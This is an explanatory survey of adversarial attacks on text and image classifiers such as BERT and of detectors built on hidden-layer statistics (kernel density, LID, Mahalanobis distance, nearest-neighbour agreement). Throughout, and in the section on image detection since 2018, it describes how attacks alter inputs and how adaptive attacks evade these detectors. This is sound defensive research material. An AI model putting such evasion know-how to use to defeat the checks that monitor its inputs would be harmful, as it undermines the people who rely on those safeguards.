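# Detecting adversarial text from a model's learned representations

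## Adversarial text and two ways to defend a classifier

An adversarial text is an input that someone has altered, usually by changing a few words or characters, so that a language classifier mislabels it while a human reader understands it as before. Researchers first described the effect in image recognition, where tiny changes to the pixels can change a neural network's label, and later found it in text. Spam filters, toxicity filters and programs that sort customer reviews all rely on text classifiers, so these errors have practical consequences. A defender can try to build a classifier that resists the alterations, or can leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect altered texts. Many detection methods use the numbers that the classifier computes before it assigns a label.

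### What a classifier computes

A text classifier takes a piece of text and returns one label from a fixed list, with a probability for each label. For a film review, the labels might be positive and negative.

Much of the research on detection uses a model called BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced it as a general-purpose transformer, a neural network that processes all the words of a text together, so that what it computes for one word depends on the others. BERT splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and places a special classification marker in front of them. The smaller standard version has 12 layers, and each layer computes a vector of 768 numbers for every token. To classify the text, the model uses only the last layer's vector for the marker at the front. Call that vector $h$. A final step multiplies it by a table of weights $W$, with one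 row for each label, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(hW^\top)$$

Training on labelled examples adjusts $W$ and all the layers beneath it. Devlin and colleagues warn that $h$ is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before this training. Afterwards, $h$ holds the information the model needs to tell the labels apart.

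The vector $h$ is a learned representation, the numbers that a layer of a network computes for an input. The defender usually has the training texts and can compute their representations to see where ordinary texts of each class tend to fall. An altered text's representation has to move far enough to change the label. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) hypothesize that it will land in a region where the training texts are sparse. This hypothesis could fail for a good enough alteration.

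It is also unclear which representation a detector should use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, still describes BERT as classifying from the first token's vector, but notes that this discards information held in other tokens and in the middle layers. One of the detectors in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) uses the first token's vector from all 12 layers, while Yoo and colleagues use only the last layer.

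### What counts as an adversarial example

Yoo and colleagues give a definition that fits most of the work on text. Let $x$ be the original text, $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ the altered one, $F$ the classifier under attack (the victim classifier) and $F^*$ an ideal labeller that is always right, for which human judges stand in. The attack succeeds if

$$F^*(x) = F(x) \neq F(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) \quad\text{and}\quad C_i(x, x_{\mathrm{adv}}) = 1 \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,c.$$

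The equality on the left means the classifier was right about the original, so a text it already got wrong does not count. The inequality means its answer has changed. Each $C_i$ is a test of similarity between the two texts and equals 1 if they pass.

This formula doesn't include the true label of the altered text. The similarity tests have to ensure that the label hasn't changed, but occasionally even a faithful synonym changes it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

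For images, the similarity test can be a plain distance between two lists of pixel values. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) points out that text has no such natural measure, because words are symbols and can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly darker. Morris and colleagues sort the constraints used instead into four kinds and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates the constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" violates the one on grammar. Scrambling the letters violates the constraint on overlap, which limits how many characters can differ. Opening the line with "Am I gonna" keeps the meaning and grammar but violates the constraint against looking suspicious, since Shakespeare never used "gonna".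 Which constraints apply depends on the attacker's situation. For example, people who knowingly share an illegal document do not care if it looks tampered with.

Alterations also differ in the size of the unit of text they change. Liu and colleagues show four altered versions of a favourable film review, each of which changes the predicted sentiment from positive to negative.

| Level | What the attack changes | A fragment of the result |
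|---|---|---|
| Character | Swaps, drops or adds letters | "a sotry of two misifts" |
| Word | Replaces words with supposed synonyms | "together they are opulent" |
| Phrase | Rewords the whole sentence | "Why don't you have two misfits" |
| Sentence | Keeps the review and appends unrelated words | "ready south hundred at size expected" |

The misspelled version and the one with a string of words at the end are obviously not normal writing, but both still express the original opinion. The reworded version is fluent but turns a statement into a question.

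### The attacks and the test data

An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and internal values, while one with black-box access can only submit texts and see the outputs. Gao and colleagues consider black-box access more realistic because companies tend to run their classifiers on their own servers. The six black-box attacks that recur in the detection literature all estimate which words most influence the classifier's decision and alter those words until the label changes. They differ mainly in what they replace the words with.

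- DeepWordBug, by Gao and colleagues, misspells them. "Heart" becomes "herat", which a person corrects without effort but which a model with a fixed dictionary may treat as an unknown word.
- PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and swaps names for other names of the same type. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, turned one enthusiastic film review negative by changing "funny" to "laughable".
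- TextFooler also uses synonyms. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it to keep a replacement only if the part of speech matches and an automatic measure rates the new sentence as similar to the old one.
- BAE uses a BERT language model to propose words that fit the surrounding sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, let it insert new words as well as replace old ones.
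- BERT-Attack also turns BERT against itself, and changes less of the text. On film reviews Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, where TextFooler changed 6.1%.
- TF-adjusted is TextFooler with stricter limits. Morris and colleagues kept its search method, demanded much closer synonyms and sentences, and added a grammar checker.

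All six are static attacks: their designers aimed at the classifier alone and gave no thought to a detector.

It is less certain that the results meet the definition. Jin and colleagues asked people to label TextFooler's versions of one-sentence film reviews, and the labels matched those of the originals 92% of the time. Judges also rated the similarity of the original and altered reviews at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues thought that asking about similarity was too lenient, since people may call two sentences similar because few words differ. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, below the threshold of 4 they had set. In one example counted as a success, TextFooler changed a "riveting" film with a "romantic ride" to a "baffling" one with a "sappy motorbike", so a classifier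 that labels the new version negative is arguably right.

Garg and Ramakrishnan found the same weakness by having people judge the sentiment of original and altered texts from three datasets. On one dataset, human accuracy fell from 95.7% on the originals to 79.1% on TextFooler's versions, and on the other two it fell by 7 and 11 percentage points. Their own attack did somewhat better in most comparisons but also lowered human accuracy. So a fair number of the "adversarial examples" in common use are texts whose meaning has shifted, and a detector that flags them may be partly detecting clumsy English.

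TF-adjusted is the fairer test in this respect, but it rarely succeeds. Against BERT on long film reviews, the stricter limits cut the success rate from 85.0% to 13.9%. On short film reviews, Yoo and colleagues got about 80 successful texts from about 1,700 attempts. That was too few to evaluate a detector, so they left that combination out.

Five datasets supply most of the texts.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Typical length in words |
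|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews | Positive, negative | 161 |
| Yelp | Restaurant reviews | Positive, negative | 152 |
| AG-News | News items | World, sports, business, science and technology | 44 |
| SST-2 | Short film reviews | Positive, negative | 16 |
| MultiNLI | Pairs of sentences | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 21 and 11 |

The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise, averaging 21 words) implies another (the hypothesis, averaging 11), contradicts it or does neither. These averages come from Li and colleagues; the other lengths are medians from Yoo and colleagues. Published lengths vary with the counting method. For IMDB, Jin and colleagues report an average of 215 words, while Liu and colleagues report 262.

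An attack has to change a larger share of the words in a short text than in a long one. Against BERT, TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words in IMDB reviews, or about 13 words in a review of average length. In one-sentence reviews averaging 20 words, it changed 16.7%, or three to four words.

### Correcting an input or discarding it

A proactive defence changes the model beforehand so that it classifies altered inputs correctly. The usual example is adversarial training, which adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. This takes more computing time and sometimes lowers accuracy on normal text. A reactive defence, or detection, leaves the model unchanged. It gives each incoming text a suspicion score and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. The operator then decides whether to discard the text, pass it to a person or send it to a second model built for altered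 inputs.

Yoo and colleagues argue that flagging adversarial text is better than labeling it correctly when the purpose of classifying is to learn about a population. A company that counts positive and negative reviews wants to know what its customers think, and an attacker's text is not evidence of that, however the classifier labels it.

Suppose 1,000 customers write reviews, 600 of them (60%) positive. An attacker then adds 200 negative reviews worded so that the classifier labels them positive, and the classifier makes no other mistakes. With no defence, the company counts 800 positive reviews out of 1,200, or 67%. A perfect proactive defence labels the attacker's reviews correctly as negative, so the count becomes 600 out of 1,200, or 50%, which is further from the true 60% than the count with no defence. A perfect detector removes the attacker's reviews, leaving 600 positive reviews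 out of 1,000, or 60%.

The same reasoning applies to failed attacks. A planted review that does not fool the classifier falls outside the formal definition, but Yoo and colleagues note that it still distorts the count.

The argument for discarding flagged texts applies only when the operator can do without them. A forum moderator has to decide about every message, so a correct label is more useful than no label. Discarding texts can itself distort a survey if the detector wrongly flags texts from unhappy customers more often than those from happy ones.

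### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector examines 100 adversarial and 100 clean texts, with these results at one setting of its threshold:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 adversarial texts | 80 | 20 |
| 100 clean texts | 10 | 90 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags, here 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean texts that it flags by mistake, here 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified: 80 out of 90, or 89%. The F1 score combines precision and TPR in a single number, their harmonic mean:

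$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{TPR}}{\text{precision} + \text{TPR}} = \frac{2 \times 80}{2 \times 80 + 10 + 20} \approx 84\%$$

Plain accuracy, which Liu and colleagues report, is 170 correct decisions out of 200, or 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

All of these depend on the threshold. If a more sensitive setting flagged 92 adversarial and 25 clean texts, F1 would be almost unchanged at 85%, but the detector would wrongly flag two and a half times as many clean texts. Yoo and colleagues therefore compare detectors by their TPR at a fixed FPR of 10%. (Their definition of TPR describes precision, but their figures fit the usual meaning.) F1 and precision also depend on the mix of texts, and when attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even at a low FPR.

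AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. The 200 texts above make 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs, and if the adversarial text scores higher in 9,300 of them, the AUC is 93%. Random guessing gives 50%. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold changes.

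A detector can have a respectable AUC and still be of little practical use, because AUC averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. When Yoo and colleagues ran a simple density-based detector on SST-2 reviews altered by TextFooler, it had an AUC of 79.8% but caught only a third of the attacks at a false positive rate of 10%.

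## Detectors for image classifiers built on hidden-layer statistics, 2017–2018

Density-based detection of adversarial text comes from work on image recognition. In 2017 and 2018, four research groups proposed detectors that leave a trained image classifier unchanged, record the values in its hidden layers (those between the input and the output), and use them to compare each new image with the training images. In 2022, Liu and colleagues started from these four methods in their work on text and adapted one, local intrinsic dimensionality, to BERT.

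Most of the tests used three collections of small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street, and CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. To alter an image, an attacker can compute the gradient of the classifier's error $J$, which shows how each pixel affects the error, and move every pixel a small step $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases it:

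$$x^* = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image in a single step, and the basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this in smaller steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), arguably the strongest of its time, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. All three need white-box access.

### The off-manifold assumption

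A 32 × 32 pixel colour image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and almost every such list looks like random noise. The lists that look like photographs fill only a thin, curved part of the space of all such lists, known as the data manifold. Its dimension, the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on it, is far below 3,072.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial images lie off this manifold. Earlier work had shown that moving an image along the manifold can change what it depicts. Feinman and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial change must push the image off the manifold, because it leaves the depicted object the same. This does not strictly follow, since an image can also move along the manifold and still depict the same object, as when a cat turns its head.

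Researchers expected a classifier's deeper layers to straighten the manifold of clean images, so that each class occupies a simpler region there than in pixel space. A detector can then check whether an image's representation lies near those of the training images that share its predicted label. For example, a cat image altered to be classified as a dog should have moved out of the cat region and towards the dog region without fully entering it. If it is still far from the training dogs, the detector can flag it by its distance, but if it is close to them, the detector needs other evidence, such as whether the image also lies near the boundary between the two classes.

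Later work only partly supports the assumption that adversarial images lie off the data manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) approximated the manifold with generative networks and found that ordinary adversarial images lay off it. The same experiments also produced adversarial images on the manifold, though these were much harder to find. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) needed no approximation because it used artificial data that lie exactly on a sphere, and it describes an attack that produces errors without leaving the sphere. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), attacks that stayed approximately on the manifold succeeded more often than those that left it.

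*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) points out that it is very difficult to decide whether a given natural image is on the data manifold. An adversarial image usually seems to leave the manifold but does not have to. A detector that assumes adversarial images lie off the manifold can therefore work well against ordinary attacks and still fail against an attacker who looks for errors closer to the clean data.

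### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues turned the assumption into two scores. The first estimates how densely the training images surround the new one. Let $\phi(x)$ be the representation of image $x$ in the last hidden layer, $t$ the label that the classifier has assigned, and $X_t$ the set of training images of that class. The kernel density score is

$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

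Each training image adds a number between 0 and 1 to the total, and images closer to $x$ add more. With $\sigma = 1$, an image at distance 0.5 adds 0.78 and one at distance 2 adds only 0.02. A low total means that $x$ has few close neighbours in its supposed class. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines what counts as close. If $\sigma$ is too small, the estimate has gaps even among clean images, and if it is too large, the estimate differs little between crowded and empty regions.

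To check the idea, Feinman and colleagues followed a few handwritten digits through successive steps of BIM. The density for the correct class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the predicted label changed.

The second score is meant for adversarial images that end up close to the wrong class. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Feinman and colleagues kept dropout on after training, passed each image through the network $T = 50$ times and measured how much the answers varied. If $p_{s,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ on pass $s$, and there are $C$ classes, the score is

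$$U(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} p_{s,c}^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} p_{s,c}\Big)^2\right].$$

The part in square brackets is the ordinary variance. If a class gets 0.9 on half the passes and 0.1 on the other half, its variance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. If it gets 0.5 every time, its variance is zero. The score therefore measures how much the predictions vary between passes, and predictions that are uncertain but the same on every pass do not raise it.

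On CIFAR-10, each score did better on a different version of the BIM attack. When BIM stopped as soon as the label changed, 83.4% of the adversarial images had higher uncertainty than their originals and 76.4% had lower density. When BIM continued well past that point, only 4.0% had higher uncertainty, but 98.8% had lower density. The longer attack had apparently pushed the images so far beyond the class boundary that switching off units no longer changed the model's prediction.

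Feinman and colleagues combined the scores using logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score from labelled examples. Half of the non-adversarial test images contained random noise of the same size as the attack, so the detector could not succeed by flagging every altered image. Across all attacks, the AUC was 92.6% on MNIST, 90.2% on SVHN and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. The lowest AUC for a single attack was 72.2%, for FGSM on CIFAR-10.

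Feinman and colleagues set the detector's weights using adversarial images from every attack in the test, so these figures cover only known attacks. They had themselves criticized an earlier detector for learning from such attacks. With only two weights, their detector has little capacity to memorize an attack, and the scores themselves do not depend on any particular attack. The weights could still be wrong for an attack that affects the scores differently. Most of the attacks raised uncertainty and lowered density, but the prolonged version of BIM lowered both.

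### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Density can also be the same for points whose neighbours are arranged differently. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a normal point and an adversarial one with the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance (50), the same mean distance to them (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92). Their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) was about 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

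LID measures how fast the number of neighbours grows as one looks further out from a point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, so about four times as many evenly spread points fall inside it. In a solid, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. The dimension $m$ can be read off from this growth:

$$\frac{V_2}{V_1} = \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

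For the sheet this gives $\ln 4/\ln 2 = 2$, and for the solid $\ln 8/\ln 2 = 3$. To apply the idea to data, one replaces the volume with $F(r)$, the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$. The definition then considers growth very close to $x$:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

If $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$, this expression equals $m$, as it should. In practice nobody knows $F$, so Ma and colleagues used an estimate based on the distances $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_k$ from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

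$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

The table works this out for two points with four neighbours each.

| | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to neighbours | 1.0, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0 | 1.8, 1.9, 1.95, 2.0 |
| Divided by the largest distance | 0.50, 0.75, 0.90, 1 | 0.90, 0.95, 0.975, 1 |
| Natural logarithms | −0.693, −0.288, −0.105, 0 | −0.105, −0.051, −0.025, 0 |
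| Mean of the logarithms | −0.272 | −0.0455 |
| Estimated LID | about 3.7 | about 22 |

Points A and B are the same distance from their fourth-nearest neighbours. A's other neighbours lie at a range of distances, while B's are all nearly as far away as its fourth. B's pattern is typical of high-dimensional space, where most of a ball's volume lies just under its surface.

LID depends only on the ratios between the distances to a point's neighbours, so it does not measure how far the point is from the data. If A's neighbours were all ten times as far away, its LID would still be 3.7, although its kernel density would be much lower.

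Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than clean ones. A clean image has neighbours on its own manifold, which extends in relatively few directions. An attack can change every pixel, so it can move the image in any direction, and the image's new neighbours are likely to come from several manifolds that together span many more dimensions. This explanation is an intuition, and they did not prove it.

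The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector compares each image with 100 random clean training images instead of the whole training set. It uses the 20 or 30 nearest to estimate one LID for every operation in the network, 26 in the case of CIFAR-10, and a logistic regression combines the estimates. In an example with the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack on CIFAR-10, the estimates from early operations were of no use on their own. Adversarial images began to stand out only in the last few layers, most clearly at the softmax output.

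Against C&W, LID achieved an AUC of 99.2% on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN. The combination of density and dropout uncertainty achieved 95.4%, 93.8% and 90.7% in the same tests. FGSM on CIFAR-10 was again among the hardest cases, with an AUC of 82.4% for LID.

Ma and colleagues also trained each detector on FGSM alone and tested it against other attacks on CIFAR-10. LID still performed well, with an AUC of 93.3% against C&W and 91.6% against prolonged BIM. The dropout score had an AUC of only 2.7% against prolonged BIM, because it rated almost every adversarial image as less suspicious than a clean one.

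In a further test, they changed the C&W attack so that it also tried to keep LID low. The modified attack failed on more than 95% of the images, and they concluded that knowing about the detector did not help the attacker. Soon afterwards, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, reported that LID was ineffective against adversarial images prepared on a different network, a weakness that could be exploited without knowledge of the detector.

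### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the comparison with individual neighbours by a summary of each class. They treated the representations $f(x)$ of a class as a Gaussian cloud, dense at the centre and thinner further out. Each class $c$ has its own centre $\mu_c$, the average of its training representations. All classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how far the clouds extend in each direction:

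$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top$$

The suspicion score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

$$D^2(x) = \min_c\,\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Lee and colleagues use the negative of this number as a confidence score, which is equivalent. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean images vary little.

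Consider a class in two dimensions centred on (0, 0), with variance 4 horizontally, variance 0.25 vertically and no correlation between the two. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at an ordinary distance of 2 from the centre. Their squared scores are

$$\frac{2^2}{4}+\frac{0^2}{0.25} = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0^2}{4}+\frac{2^2}{0.25} = 16.$$

The first point is one standard deviation from the centre, which is unremarkable, and the second is four, which is very rare in a Gaussian cloud.

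The choice of Gaussians has a theoretical motive. Written out, the logarithm of the density of class $c$ is

$$-\tfrac12 f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \text{constant}.$$

The first term is the same for every class because the classes share $\Sigma$, so it cancels in comparisons between them. The rest is a set of weights times $f$ plus a constant, which is the form of the scores that enter a softmax. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier. A softmax classifier need not have Gaussian representations, and Lee and colleagues say only that it "might". As evidence, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest centre by Mahalanobis distance and got about the same accuracy as the network's own output layer.

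The derivation also helps explain why a separate score is useful. The softmax probabilities do not depend on the term that cancels, even though that term can be very large for a representation far from all the training data. A classifier can therefore assign a label a probability near 1 for an image unlike any it was trained on.

Two additions improve the basic score. The detector first shifts the image slightly toward the nearest class, which tends to widen the gap between clean and abnormal images. It also combines scores from several layers in a weighted sum, with weights set by logistic regression. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of both additions by testing how well the detector rejected SVHN house numbers given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. These images are foreign to the classifier but not adversarial. At a false positive rate of 5%, the basic score detected 54.5% of them, either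 addition alone raised this to about 92%, and both together raised it to 96.4%.

For adversarial images, they reran the older detectors on two larger networks, DenseNet and ResNet. The table compares the results of these reruns against the C&W attack on CIFAR-10 with those of Ma and colleagues.

| AUC against C&W on CIFAR-10 | 12-layer network (Ma and colleagues) | DenseNet (Lee and colleagues) | ResNet (Lee and colleagues) |
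|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density plus uncertainty | 93.8% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| LID | 98.9% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | not tested | 87.3% | 95.8% |

(The introduction of Lee and colleagues' paper gives 95.8% as the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 5%, but their results list it as an AUC.)

The new method scores highest, but the size of the older methods' drop is just as informative. LID lost 17 to 19 percentage points and kernel density fell almost to chance, against an attack of the same name on the same images. The comparison is not controlled. The networks differed, and Ma and colleagues trained their detectors on 80% of the available test images, while Lee and colleagues used 10%. Lee and colleagues also measured uncertainty by the classifier's highest probability instead of by dropout. Still, an AUC of 99% on one network clearly does not guarantee a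 similar result on another.

The Mahalanobis detector worked fairly well on attacks that were not used to tune it. When Lee and colleagues set its weights using FGSM alone, its AUC against C&W on ResNet was 93.9%, slightly lower than when they used C&W itself. Against DeepFool, another attack that makes very small changes, the AUC fell from 91.6% to 78.1%.

The method depends on good estimates of the centres and the covariance, but a few unusual training examples can distort these estimates. Later detectors for text use estimates that are less sensitive to such outliers.

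### Agreement among nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used the labels of the neighbours instead of their distances. They reasoned that an altered image of a panda is close to other pandas in pixel space. If the network classifies it as a school bus, its representation must move from pandas to buses at some layer. A detector that checks every layer should therefore find neighbours whose labels differ from the network's final label.

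The procedure needs no examples of attacks:

1. Record the representation of every training image at every layer.
2. For a new image $x$, find the $k = 75$ training images with the most similar representations at each layer, and collect their labels.
3. For each possible label $j$, count the neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not $j$. Call this count $\alpha(x,j)$.
4. Compare it with the same count for a set of clean calibration images and their correct labels. The share of calibration images with a count at least as high is $p_j(x)$.
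5. Choose the label with the highest $p_j(x)$. This highest value is the credibility of the prediction, and a low credibility marks the image as suspicious.

Suppose a network has four layers, and each image has 300 neighbours in total across them. For one handwritten digit, 240 neighbours are sevens and 60 are ones, so the count against "seven" is 60. If 45 of 750 calibration images have counts of 60 or more, $p_7$ is 6%. The count against "one" is 240, and if no calibration image has a count that high, $p_1$ is zero. The method predicts "seven", since $p$ is zero for every other label. The prediction's credibility is only 6%, because few clean images have so many neighbours with a different label.

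If new clean images resemble the calibration images, at most about 6% of them will have a credibility of 6% or less. An operator can therefore choose the false positive rate in advance by using that rate as the credibility threshold. The other three methods need a separate step to set a threshold.

Unlike them, this method also replaces the network's answer with its own, without changing the weights. This barely changed accuracy on clean images and often recovered the correct label on adversarial ones. The table gives the accuracy of the network alone, followed by the accuracy with the neighbours. GTSRB is a dataset of 43 types of traffic sign.

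| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.1% → 54.9% | 9.3% → 28.6% | 12.3% → 22.3% |
| BIM | 0.7% → 16.8% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 6.5% → 13.6% |
| C&W | 0.7% → 94.4% | 4.7% → 80.5% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

Recovering the correct label worked well for C&W images and poorly for BIM images. Papernot and McDaniel found that C&W images had fewer neighbours with the wrong label, which made the correct one easier to recover. They suspected that BIM gives an image some real characteristics of the wrong class.

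The method can detect an adversarial image that it still mislabels only if it assigns the image low credibility. Papernot and McDaniel report credibility below 0.5 for most adversarial images. But flagging everything below 0.5 could also flag up to about half of the clean images, so the method's usefulness as a detector depends on how many adversarial images fall below 0.05 or 0.1.

They also tried an attack designed for their method, which makes the first layer's representation of an image resemble that of an image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of SVHN images. They did not consider this a serious failure because the successful images they displayed were either ambiguous or actually showed the wrong digit. If all the successful images were like this, they would not be adversarial examples by the usual definition, but a grid of examples is weak evidence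 for that when the attack succeeds so often.

### Image detection since 2018

By 2018, attacks designed to evade such detectors had defeated many of them, including LID. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that circumvented seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year.

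LID and Mahalanobis distance are still the standard baselines for new image detectors, for example in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026). *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance detected typical white-box attacks well in tests on medical scans, but describes it as still vulnerable to attacks that adapt to it.

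In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied LID, kernel density, Mahalanobis distance and the average distance to the nearest neighbours to models that match images with text. On one version of CLIP, a widely used model of this type, all four had an AUC above 96% against static attacks on image classification. They then tested attacks that took the detector into account, on the task of matching images with captions. The AUC of the neighbour distance, which had been close to 100% on CLIP, stayed below 75% on every model and dataset. LID did better on one dataset, at 84% to 95%, but fell as low as 32% on the other. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call the approach robust under these conditions, which is fair for some of the LID results but hard to reconcile with the rest.

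In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked each detector directly and found an even larger drop in detection performance. On CIFAR-10, a simplified Mahalanobis detector that ignores correlations had an AUC of 0.55%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

Their own detector is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on images made to fool both. An image is suspicious if the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's label. Under direct attack on CIFAR-10, the verifier had an AUC of 79% and caught 39% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 5%. It caught only 3% when the attack was limited in the overall size of the change instead of the largest change to any one pixel. These results fit what Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position*, that robustness to small, bounded changes is "largely unsolved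 to this day".

The verifier's advantage depends on training with adversarial images, not on hidden-layer statistics. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used such statistics only to make the training images harder, by giving them hidden-layer values typical of the wrong class. Without this step, the AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from 79% to 83%, although the verifier became less accurate on clean images. When they instead left out the training on adversarial images, the AUC fell to 1%.

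## Adversarial training as the first defence for text

While researchers working on images were building detectors, those working on text mostly tried to make the classifier more robust, mainly through adversarial training. A detector is worth having only if it offers something that adversarial training does not.

### The min-max objective

Let $f_\theta$ be a classifier with weights $\theta$, $L$ its loss (a number that measures how wrong an answer is) and $B(x)$ the set of permitted altered versions of a text $x$. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training texts small. Adversarial training does the same for the worst permitted version of each text:

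$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over training examples, each a text $x$ with its correct label $y$. The inner step (max) searches for the alteration that most increases the classifier's loss, and the outer step (min) adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The two steps have to alternate because changing the weights can change which alteration is worst.

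For images, repeated small gradient steps, like those of the BIM attack, approximate the inner step well. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes such steps and moves the image back whenever it goes beyond the permitted distance. Words can't change slightly, so this method doesn't carry over to text. The gradient can help identify which words matter, but following it rarely leads to another real word.

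The alternative is to search through combinations of substitutes, but there are far too many to try. In a 20-word sentence with 10 substitutes per word, there are 4,845 ways to choose four words and 10,000 ways to replace them, so about 48 million variants have exactly four changes. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, give the total number of variants for $N$ words with $M$ substitutes each as $(M+1)^N-1$, which is about $7\times10^{20}$ here. Film reviews are longer, and even with at most eight substitutes per word, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted $10^{31}$ variants for the median IMDB review.

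Attacks therefore use shortcuts, but these can still require running the classifier tens of thousands of times for a single text. Many also run a second neural network to check that the text's meaning has not changed. Strict adversarial training would repeat all this for every training text after every weight update.

### Adding attacked texts to the training data

The simplest compromise is to run a known attack on the training texts beforehand, add the altered texts with their original labels, and train on everything. This requires one round of attacks and a longer training run. Yoo and Qi note that most early studies tested the trained model only against the attack that had generated the training examples, where improvement is to be expected.

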